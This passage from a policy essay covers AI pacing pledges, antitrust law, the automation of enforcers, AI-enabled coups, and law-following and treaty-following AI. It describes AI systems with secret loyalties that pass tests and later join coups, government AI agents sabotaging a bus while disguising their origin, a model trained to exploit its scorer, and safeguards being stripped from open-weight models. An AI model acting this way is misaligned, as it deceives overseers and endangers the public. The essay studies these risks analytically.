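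Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the study, thinks it already has. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already passed an early-warning threshold. These good-faith disagreements about a difficult measurement would matter much more if a rival had promised to slow down as soon as Anthropic admitted crossing the threshold.

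Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusions either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are sensible, and the second concerns safety. He also said that this study was separate from Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators, so the redactions aren't evidence that it broke that promise. Still, the public has to trust METR as well as Anthropic, and both are private organisations.

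### Why a company might break its promise

A toy example shows why companies might break a shared pledge to slow down. Suppose there are five companies. Slowing costs a company 10 in lost business and makes the world safer by an amount worth 4 to each of the five. A company that slows alone therefore ends up 6 worse off. If all five slow, each gains 20 in safety and loses 10 in business, so each ends up 10 better off. But a company that races while the other four slow gains 16 and loses no business, so each has a reason to break the pledge.

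The pledge can survive if the other companies stop slowing down once they catch one cheating. Suppose they notice after one period and never slow down again. Keeping the pledge is worth 10 in every period, while cheating is worth 16 once and nothing afterwards. A company then keeps its word if it values each period at least 0.375 times as much as the one before. If the others take two periods to notice, the figure rises to about 0.61. Embedded evaluators could therefore help sustain a pledge by detecting cheating sooner. But quick detection won't deter a company that expects the race to be over within a year, because it doesn't care much about later periods.

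Companies outside the pledge make it harder to keep. If customers move to a company that never joined, slowing costs the members more. Once that cost passes 20 in the example, the pledge isn't worth keeping even if all five members are completely honest. Chinese developers, who are only months behind by some measures, didn't sign the White House accord.

Investors add to the pressure. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially in summer 2026 to go public, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. At those prices, buyers are paying for rapid growth. Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public interest against profit, but members of the public can't sue them for getting the balance wrong. Shareholders may also favor a slowdown if every rival joined, since that would protect their investment.

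### When competitors agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. The second of Amodei's three steps may therefore be illegal without a change in the law.

A 1978 Supreme Court case is a serious obstacle to mutual restraint among AI companies. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence, reasoning that Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so competitors can't excuse a ban on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making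 a similar argument.

Competition lawyers still disagree about such agreements. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increases output, and that the law protects restraints incidental to a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies harmed their case by talking about slowing down when they could have talked about developing safety tests together, with later releases as a side effect. On his reasoning, an agreement that every new model must pass the same three-month test would be easier to defend than one to release nothing for three months, even if both caused the same delay.

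Carmakers began by cooperating legitimately on technology to reduce emissions, but then agreed not to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies would be agreeing to take more care than the law requires, so the case is weak evidence that regulators would punish them. But it shows why regulators distrust competitors who meet to discuss safety.

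Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the alleged slowdown, claiming that it could harm paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Public promises may help commit a company to restraint, but plaintiffs can also use them as evidence in an antitrust case.

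The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* says lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worry it would strengthen the largest developers. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane says in Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* that the three companies can work together on safety without an exemption. They are also reportedly planning an industry standards body.

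It is reasonable to suspect a cartel, because a limit on training would suit companies that already have the best models, and the public couldn't easily tell whether a company was delaying out of caution or for profit. But competition law blocks the part of Amodei's plan that most depends on mutual restraint, while leaving legal the unilateral pauses that companies find hardest to sustain. Congress could allow agreements about named hazards while still forbidding any discussion of prices or customers, and require the companies to publish the terms.

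### Parties or subjects?

Many people object to treating AI companies as parties. In their view, an AI company is subject to the state, like a bank or a chemical manufacturer, and its job is to obey the law. They argue that a government that negotiates with a company as an equal gives unelected executives a say over rules that should bind the company. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) describes the request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse and calls for rules for safety talks between companies until Washington provides real leadership.

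Unlike a pledge, a law binds companies that never agreed to it, so an American developer can't gain by staying out. It also avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that slows down to obey a statute hasn't made an agreement with its competitors.

Existing laws do only part of this. California's 2025 law on frontier developers requires the largest to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. The state can therefore penalize a company for breaking commitments it chose to make. But the company can change those commitments if it publishes its reasons, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is one millionth of the value of a $1 trillion company.

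The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. However, it covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory. Neither law limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the industry, which could lead to enforcement but does not itself set any rules.

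The legal view is right that AI companies should not have the final word. The leading companies control dangerous capabilities, but they are weak on commitment and independence and have little accountability to the public. A government that treated them as equal parties would give them the standing of an East India Company without the power to honour a peace. Companies can still restrain themselves and accept outside evaluators, and both steps are worthwhile while a government relies on what Trump has praised as "self-policing". But evaluators' findings have to affect decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that otherwise the arrangement "may not amount to much".

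A republican should also hesitate before letting a government completely absorb the companies. Negarchy includes divided power within a country, and a company that can refuse an order is a small check on the officials who give it. Anthropic's refusal to accept the defence department's terms was such a check, even though no voter had chosen Anthropic to impose it. The check works only while the government needs the company's people and models and can't replace them with its own.

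## What becomes of restraint when force no longer needs human enforcers?

Soldiers, police officers and officials can refuse a government that needs them, just as companies can, and republican writers were thinking about this centuries before there were AI companies. A ruler who needs many people to carry out violence has to keep most of them willing, but no longer has to if machines can do their work.

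### Why republicans preferred militias

The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that a tyrant may drive his subjects like animals, but has to lead his own guards "by their opinion". It therefore matters who the guards are. Republicans in England and America distrusted standing armies because professional soldiers were paid by the ruler and lived apart from everyone else. Militiamen were part-time soldiers who lived in the towns a tyrant might order them to attack. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

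James Madison quantified the argument in *Federalist* No. 46 (1788). He estimated that a country could keep at most about one per cent of its people in a standing army, which for the United States meant 25,000 or 30,000 men. A militia of nearly half a million armed citizens could oppose them, outnumbering the army by at least 16 to one.

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that a militia would lose to a well-trained standing army, and that such an army was no danger to liberty if its officers had a stake in the existing constitution. Most republics eventually agreed and hired professionals. They gave up the armed citizenry but kept a weaker form of the check it had provided, because professional soldiers are also citizens and can still refuse an order.

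### How nuclear weapons weakened the check

Deudney argues that nuclear weapons had already put vast force in very few hands, which he calls nuclear despotism. As van Buuren reconstructs the argument in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, a missile can arrive within minutes, and a government that wants to retaliate may have to decide before the attack destroys its weapons or its leaders. A legislature can't debate in that time, so the decision falls to one person. Because war could break out on any day, that person holds this emergency power permanently.

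In every nuclear-armed state for which information is available, the executive decides whether to launch. Two military officials have to verify a launch order in France, and two people have to authorise one in Israel. The scholar Elaine Scarry calls the American arrangement a "thermonuclear monarchy" and argues that the Constitution doesn't permit it.

But speed can't justify all of this, because, as van Buuren points out, only retaliation is so urgent. By an American estimate from 1985, a Soviet attack on Europe would have left the president two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, which is long enough to consult Congress. So part of nuclear despotism is a choice governments have made. Even if Congress were consulted, though, a launch would be impossible to reverse and would kill people in other countries who had no vote on it.

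Nuclear weapons are also useless for most of the work of ruling. A president who can destroy a foreign capital in half an hour still needs thousands of people to clear a square, collect taxes or run a prison. Rulers' need for human enforcers therefore continued to restrain them at home, but AI could now weaken that restraint.

### How machines could replace the people who refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways human security forces restrain a government. The government can't badly mistreat its forces or the people they come from, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders.

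AI could weaken both restraints well before it fully replaces any enforcer, by making each one more productive. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and many more informers. Much of the Stasi's work was reading letters, listening to calls and keeping files, which AI models can do. If a ruler needed only a tenth as many enforcers, he could keep the most loyal and dismiss the rest.

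Machines could take over the tasks that people are most likely to refuse, such as firing on a crowd. The remaining staff, who would repair vehicles or manage data far from the violence, might not know what they were helping to do. Officials could lose their power to obstruct orders in the same way. A clerk who doubts an arrest list can misplace it or ask for a signature, but software that processes the list has no such discretion unless somebody builds it in.

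Suppose, as a toy example, that a ruler orders 1,000 soldiers to fire on demonstrators, and that the order fails if more than 100 refuse. If each soldier independently has a 15 per cent chance of refusing, about 150 will refuse and the order will almost certainly fail. If the soldiers are replaced by 1,000 machines that run the same model and all act alike, a 15 per cent chance of refusal means that the ruler succeeds 85 per cent of the time. Real soldiers don't decide independently, since they watch each other and refusal can spread or die out quickly. But a ruler can never be sure beforehand what they will do, whereas engineers can test a model on hypothetical orders and retrain it until it obeys.

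Governments also depend on their people for money. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future automated economy to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or other resources. Such governments depend less on taxpayers, so they have less reason to listen to them. They can also buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

Iran under the Shah shows why restraint depends more on a ruler's need for enforcers than on his need for taxpayers. Oil revenue had largely freed the Shah from needing his subjects' taxes. But oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the monarchy fell. A ruler with automated oil fields and an automated army would not have faced an oil workers' strike or an army that declared itself neutral.

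### Coups without soldiers, and drift without a plot

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors.

- **Singular loyalty:** the head of a government or army could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him or her, and so would need no human supporters.
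- **Secret loyalties:** people who build AI systems could train them to serve their makers while appearing to serve everyone else. Military robots might pass every security test, then take part in a coup after the army has deployed them.
- **Exclusive access:** a few officials or executives could have sole use of the best AI for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design, and use it to gain power until a coup was possible.

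A president could exploit singular loyalty openly by issuing orders that look like an ordinary efficiency drive. Secret loyalties are more useful to somebody without formal authority, such as an engineer or a company executive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds foreign hackers to the list. An attacker who captures the software commanding an automated army gains control of the whole army, rather than just disabling a single tank.

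Kulveit and colleagues think the check could disappear without anyone plotting to remove it. A state that keeps people in its armed forces may fear falling behind one that automates. Finance ministries will notice that software costs less than staff. Rulers will like officials who don't take bribes, build followings or object on principle. Each decision may look sensible, and elections may continue, but as politicians need people less for anything besides votes, they will have less reason to respect the results.

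No state yet has an army or police force that can do without people, but governments are using AI to make coercion easier. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares such systems across types of regime and finds the same design choices in democracies and autocracies, including heavy reliance on automation, centralised data, and links between civilian administration and military systems. These choices can increase a government's coercive capacity even when the AI is not especially accurate or advanced. This is evidence that existing AI can help a government control its people, but not that it can replace human enforcers. It also suggests that it would be a mistake to delay writing rules until force is fully automated.

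### Why it matters to other countries

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who had to fight a war, pay for it and repair the damage would hesitate to start one. Citizens would not have to fight if the forces were automated, and they might pay much less if the economy were automated too.

The same reasoning applies to treaties. Suppose that a government would gain B by breaking an agreement, that other states would then impose a penalty F, and that its own people would impose a penalty D through lost elections, strikes, resignations and leaks. The government keeps the agreement when

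B ≤ F + D

If B is 10, F is 6 and D is 5, the treaty holds. If automation cuts D to 1, the treaty fails unless other states can raise the penalty they impose, F, from 6 to 9. They might manage this against a weak state, but hardly against one with a decisive strategic advantage.

The penalty at home has sometimes fallen on governments that keep an agreement, because a nationalist public may want it broken. Patell and Guest warn that voters may also forgive a broken promise to a rival. So losing the penalty at home would matter most for agreements that people actively want. Public alarm about fallout helped bring about the 1963 test ban, and a government that could ignore its public would have felt much less of that pressure.

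Automation would also make treaty violations easier to hide, since a secret project that needs fewer workers has fewer people who might report it.

Deudney also sees pressure in the other direction, from relations among states to politics within them. The greater the threats from outside, the more a democracy will give up its own checks for speed and secrecy. An AI arms race could therefore push governments to replace their human enforcers with AI, which would make it harder to hold those governments to the agreements that might end the race.

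Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country could insist that its adversaries keep human control of their armed forces. An American general could prefer this without trusting Chinese officers, as long as the general thinks officers who can hesitate are less dangerous than machines that can't. Neither side alone would have to give up the advantage of using machines, so this would be ordinary mutual restraint.

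The American Constitution provides a republican precedent by guaranteeing every state in the union "a Republican Form of Government". The states had an interest in each other's internal order because a despot in one could threaten the others. Modern governments would resist making such a promise to foreigners, and compliance would be difficult to verify. An inspector can count soldiers, but can't easily tell whether drones can operate without them.

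### How good was the old check?

Human enforcers have often failed to refuse orders when the victims are people they despise or don't know. The historian Christopher Browning describes how, in July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion offered his nearly 500 men the chance to opt out of killing the Jews of Józefów, in Poland. Only about a dozen accepted at first. The battalion shot some 1,500 people that day.

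Refusal can also fail because the ruler finds someone else to carry out the order. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the demonstrators around Tiananmen Square. The Chinese leadership removed Xu, who went to prison, and brought in units from several regions, which cleared the square in June.

In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig. The authorities had assembled thousands of police and soldiers, but some members of the factory militias had refused to turn out, the local commanders hesitated, and nobody opened fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

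These cases suggest that refusal is an unreliable restraint that mostly protects people whom the soldiers regard as their own. But rulers still have to plan for it, which limits what they dare to order. They also spend money on rotating garrisons, paying guards well and recruiting them from loyal regions. An automated force would remove the uncertainty about whether orders will be followed, which rulers face even in the many cases when human soldiers would have obeyed.

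Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out politics. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but not feedback that might slow it down, so they depict society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people act on what they expect a technology to do, and they organise for and against it. Jedlička thinks some of the worst upheaval may come from the expectation of powerful AI, as well as from the AI itself.

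The loss of human enforcers may not be inevitable, because police unions, army officers and civil servants all have reasons to oppose their own replacement and are unusually well placed to do so. But their opposition has the most leverage while the government still needs them. If a society waits until the harm is obvious, strikes may no longer have any effect.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises another objection, arguing that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rely on loyalty, sacrifice and fear, but a machine can only simulate loyalty, and the secret police can't frighten it into confessing. Rulers would face unpredictable software and a growing number of citizens with no work and no reason to support them.

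Rulers who think about this may be more cautious. That is little comfort to their subjects, because when a ruler loses control of an automated army, control doesn't return to the people. If the economy can run without them, discontented citizens also lack the leverage that the Iranian oil workers had.

Automated forces still need chips, electricity, spare parts and repairs. Around 2011, the US Air Force needed about 170 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock. If robots need large maintenance teams, the power to refuse will move from soldiers to technicians and foreign suppliers. A chip embargo by Taiwan and the Netherlands would be a serious threat to a government that planned to rule through automated forces for decades.

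Dependence on technicians and suppliers is a better check on keeping power than on seizing it. A coup may be over in a day, and fully charged robots can work through a mechanics' strike for that long. Chips already in a data centre will run for years without new deliveries. The dependence will shrink further if robots learn to do the repairs.

### Machines that refuse

If people are no longer there to refuse unlawful orders, engineers could try to build machines that refuse them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes work should obey their users only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

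O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a team of government AI agents that learns a political candidate will cross the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan in a self-driving bus. The agents hack the bus and steer it off the bridge, imitating the coding style of known foreign hackers to hide who did it. Human soldiers would have a duty to disobey an order to do this. AI agents currently have no legal duties, so O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to give them duties without giving them rights.

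Suing the government afterwards is a weak substitute, because immunity rules often protect both officials and the state. The agents therefore have to be designed to obey the law. Older proposals for such agents required programmers to translate laws into code, but current models can read and reason about statutes directly. Anthropic and OpenAI already tell their models not to take part in illegal activity.

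Making a model refuse reliably without making it useless is harder. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, refused between 85 and 99 per cent of requests that broke OpenAI's rules but complied with only 71 to 85 per cent of acceptable ones. The tests covered chatbot content, and later models may do better, but no army would accept equipment that refused a seventh of its lawful orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) separates the legal case for law-following agents from the question of whether training can really produce them.

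Human enforcers sometimes refuse, out of conscience, to carry out orders that are legal but cruel. The Chinese government had declared martial law before it sent troops into Beijing, so a law-following army might well have carried out the order that General Xu refused. But a machine that reliably applied laws against murder would have protected the Jews of Józefów better than the 500 policemen did, if the regime hadn't rewritten those laws. Law-following AI therefore protects people best where the law is good and the ruler can't change it alone.

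A government that wants obedient machines can remove the limit on their obedience, because it chooses, runs and can retrain the models. The best time to insist on the limit is before purchase. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say that before giving agents government power, officials should verify that they will obey the law even when told to break it. A legislature could refuse to fund agents that haven't passed this check. After purchase, a court would need proof that a ministry was still running the approved version. Some engineers propose checking treaty compliance with chips that sign a record of the software they run, and such chips could also give a domestic court that proof.

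Another remedy is to require several independent authorities to approve dangerous orders. For example, an automated force might deploy against citizens only if a commander, a judge and a legislative committee had each signed the order with a separate digital key. Governments can't easily do this for nuclear retaliation, which may have to be ordered within minutes, but they seldom need to use force at home that quickly.

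If each of the three authorities would approve an unlawful order 10 per cent of the time, and they decide independently, all three would approve it only once in a thousand. If the same president has appointed all of them, the chance may be close to 10 per cent. Vetoes can also stop justified orders. If each authority independently blocks 10 per cent of these, together they will block 27 per cent. Such a system therefore suits large or lethal operations better than ordinary policing.

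Neither remedy would work if somebody had trained the machines to serve a hidden master. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for secret loyalties, and some evidence suggests that these can succeed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave a model a concealed goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth failed because it could only talk to the model and couldn't examine its weights or training data, so an auditor needs deep access. The hidden goal was also fairly mild, since the model was trained only to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. A clever plotter might hide a loyalty that became active only on one signal.

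Davidson and his co-authors also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This would restore some of the variety that copies of one model lack, so a plotter would have to corrupt several companies at once. Governments could go further by dividing command. In the Philadelphian system, the states had their own militias alongside the small federal army. An equivalent today might give regional governments their own automated forces, running different software. That would make a coup harder, but it would also make civil war easier, as state militias did in the United States in 1861.

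These safeguards all need someone outside the chain of command who can insist on them, such as a court, a legislature, an auditor or a company that can withhold its models. They would be much easier to set up while courts can still rely on human police to enforce their rulings.

### An AI enforcer between rivals

The obedience that makes automated force dangerous within a state might be useful between states. Rivals often can't trust each other's promises, and they have little trust in international bodies, whose staff may favor their own countries, protect their careers or take bribes. If two governments could build a machine that would certainly keep an agreement, they might be able to make bargains that no human institution could enforce.

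*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a modest version, in which a state's AI agents would loyally follow its instructions except when an action would breach a particular treaty. The agents would use the treaty's text as a fixed reference and interpret it under the ordinary international rules or with help from a special tribunal. Scale AI has already set a small commercial precedent by marketing a military model, Defense Llama, on the basis that its training data included the international laws of war.

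This could ease the commitment problem that Powell described. If a rising state's future army consisted of agents that would refuse to attack, its promise of restraint would no longer depend on its future leaders. That would be a detailed version of what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, and it would have the same weakness. Even if 99 per cent of a state's agents followed the treaty, the state could cheat by keeping a second set without the limit and giving them the forbidden work, and a rival would have to rule this out.

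Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence could make possible a much stronger kind of institution, able to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift from their purposes as members die, change their minds or reinterpret the founding documents. An institution using artificial general intelligence could avoid this by storing a detailed statement of its goals digitally and comparing copies to correct errors. With three copies, it could repair a corrupted one from the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming corrupted in a year, a majority will be corrupted in about three years in a million. They assume that most of the world's economic and military power backs the institution and that it can defend itself against attack.

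Such a system would be an attractive enforcer of an agreement between the United States and China because it could inspect a secret laboratory, report only whether the laboratory had broken the agreement, and then erase everything else it had learned, which no human inspector can do. Each government would also search the system thoroughly for a secret loyalty to the other. They may therefore audit it better than any government would audit its own system, though both would also be tempted to plant a secret loyalty to themselves.

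The difficulty arises when the rules are wrong. Ordinary treaties let states renegotiate or leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, allowed either superpower to withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States eventually did. If a set of rules has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming seriously harmful, for instance because of a new technology, the chance of this happening is about 40 per cent within 50 years and about 87 per cent within 200 years, and it is practically certain over millions of years.

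The parties could keep the power to switch the enforcer off, but they would have to decide how many of them must agree. Suppose each party has a 10 per cent chance in a given year of wanting to stop a good enforcer for selfish reasons, and a 70 per cent chance of recognising a faulty one. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

| Parties | Votes needed to stop the enforcer | Chance of stopping a good enforcer | Chance of stopping a faulty one |
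|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 19% | 91% |
| 2 | 2 | 1% | 49% |
| 5 | 1 | 41% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 17% |

If five powers control an enforcer, requiring three votes to stop it works fairly well. Two powers have no comparably good rule, because either each can escape enforcement whenever it likes or both must agree that something has gone wrong. An enforcer controlled only by the United States and China would therefore be harder to design than one controlled by several powers, even though the agreement would be easier to negotiate. Majority rule also has a drawback, since the two outvoted powers would remain subject to an enforcer they wanted to stop.

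Votes also matter only if the enforcer can't resist them. An institution strong enough to defend itself against every outside threat could also defend itself against its founders. In Deudney's terms, this would be a hierarchy because everyone would be subordinate to one power, even if its rules were fair and all the parties had agreed to them. Treaty-following agents inside each state's own forces come closer to negarchy, because no central power commands them and each state is bound only as tightly as the others. A central enforcer would be closer to mutual restraint if it could inspect and report but had no weapons, and if the parties kept control of its chips and electricity.

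The founders could also make the machine's authority expire after, say, five years unless they renewed it. A fault would then do limited damage, and if the parties couldn't agree to renew, they would return to anarchy rather than stay under the machine's rule permanently. But a state that expected to be much stronger in five years would only have to wait for that authority to expire, and its rivals would know this.

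## Can restraint among states stop small groups and individuals?

Even an enforcer that made every government keep its agreements would not bind small groups or individuals. The United States and China can bargain because each knows who the other is, can watch what the other does and can punish it for cheating. None of this is true of a lone attacker unknown to the police. Governments can't negotiate with him, and if he expects to die in the attack, the threat of punishment would do little to deter him.

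Violence by small groups and individuals is the hardest case for republican security theory because it reopens a problem that states had largely solved. If small groups could kill on a huge scale, then even if governments treated each other well, every country would return internally to the first anarchy, which people formed states to escape.

### Omniviolence

Deudney calls this condition omniviolence, a word he used in the title of a 2010 chapter, "Omniviolence, Arms Control, and Limited Government", in Tulis and Macedo's *The Limits of Constitutional Democracy* (2011). His wider theory suggests that arms control protects liberty at home as well as peace abroad. A government that thinks any citizen might destroy a city will want to watch every citizen. If states can keep the weapons scarce through arms control, their governments have less reason to watch everyone and can stay limited.

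Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019) measures the danger by the ratio of killers to killed. It borrows an example from computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which three people release ten million tiny armed drones over New York. If one in ten drones killed someone, the three would have killed a million people. Armies could already kill that many, but they needed thousands of soldiers, any of whom might refuse.

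Governments may be able to prevent the attack in this example, because someone must first manufacture and sell ten million armed drones. Russell supposes that companies will sell them as they now sell guns, but governments could forbid those sales. Omniviolence is harder to prevent when the attacker needs only information and common materials.

In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), Deudney also argues that as destructive power has spread, it has become easier for actors to destroy one another but harder for them to conquer one another. States usually grew by conquest, so the spread of weapons blocks that route to a world state. It leaves people more exposed to each other without producing a ruler who could protect them.

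### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In fact a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In Deudney's terms, that difficulty was a restraint supplied by nature. Nobody knew in advance that a bomb would need materials so hard to make, and the next dangerous discovery may have no such restraint.

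Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

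Whether small groups can threaten civilisation depends on how easy an attack is relative to the harm it does. Suppose a five-person team could build one small nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive, so this might not make civilisation vulnerable. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, a single success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

Bostrom distinguishes the danger from states from the danger from individuals. A technology that rewards whichever state strikes first can tempt even ordinary leaders, but there are few leaders, and even a small change in how they regard each other can help. Mutual restraint is meant for that problem. Hardly any individuals want to cause such harm, but so many may have the means that someone eventually tries.

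Bostrom's general remedy for the threat from individuals combines policing good enough to stop almost anyone who prepares an act of mass destruction with global governance strong enough to make every state provide that policing. If a technology were deadly enough, one lax country would endanger everyone. He therefore compares a state that refused the necessary surveillance, even to protect a constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

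Nick Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. The post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and questions the assumption that technology must keep developing.

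A few groups do want to kill on a large scale. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and hurt nobody. It then killed 13 people with nerve gas on the city's underground in 1995. The cult lacked the skill to kill as many people as it wanted, and better technical advice might have helped it.

### Why the number of capable people matters

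Suppose that n people can each do catastrophic harm, and that each independently has a chance p of trying in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses a p of 1 in 10,000. All the numbers are invented.

| People able to do the harm | Chance of an attempt within one year | Chance of an attempt within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
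| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

In the table, the danger rises only because more people have the means to do harm, not because anyone becomes more violent. States could therefore limit the danger by keeping those means to a small number of people, even if they never learned which people were dangerous.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the 10,000 people belonged to 100 groups whose members always acted together, and each group had a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying, the yearly chance of an attempt would be 1 per cent, though each attempt would involve 100 people. Copying, by contrast, could make attempts more likely. Bostrom expects one spectacular attack to give other people the idea, so attempts could come in clusters.

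The example also assumes that everyone is equally likely to attack, whatever their skills. At present, making a dangerous virus takes years of training, during which people become known to their colleagues and build careers they could lose. This probably makes capable people less likely than average to attack. If AI replaced the training, it would remove that filter, and p could rise along with n.

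Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Suppose that devastation takes between 1 and 10,000 attackers, and that each factor of ten in that range is equally likely. If 1,000 people are willing to attack, there is a 75 per cent chance that they are enough. Halving their number lowers that chance only to about 67 per cent. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to suggest that halving the number of people willing to attack, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He thinks screening works better just after a discovery, when perhaps only specialists in a few laboratories can use it.

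### How quickly AI capabilities reach ordinary people

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can often remove its safeguards with some further training. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones therefore sets a rough limit on how long safeguards can keep a capability from the public. AISI put this lag at four to seven months for hacking. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that it averaged about three months on a general index of capability.

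The best open-weight models are too large for most home computers, which adds a further delay. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top-end gaming card could run AI that matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. But developers can tune small models to do well on tests, so a small model with the same score as a larger one may be less useful over weeks of difficult work.

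Prices are also falling quickly. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 on a common test of knowledge fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. At these prices, money will hardly limit who can ask an AI model for advice. More recently, the cost of breaking into AISI's hardened test network fell by more than half between two versions of Astra.

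Access to advice matters much less if people can't carry it out. An AI agent can do the work of hacking itself because hacking takes place on computers, but somebody still has to handle living cells to make a pathogen.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on this comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They produced a harmless virus, and nobody told them which methods or materials to use.

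The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with it and 55.3 per cent without it. That difference fell just short of significance for the full group but was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

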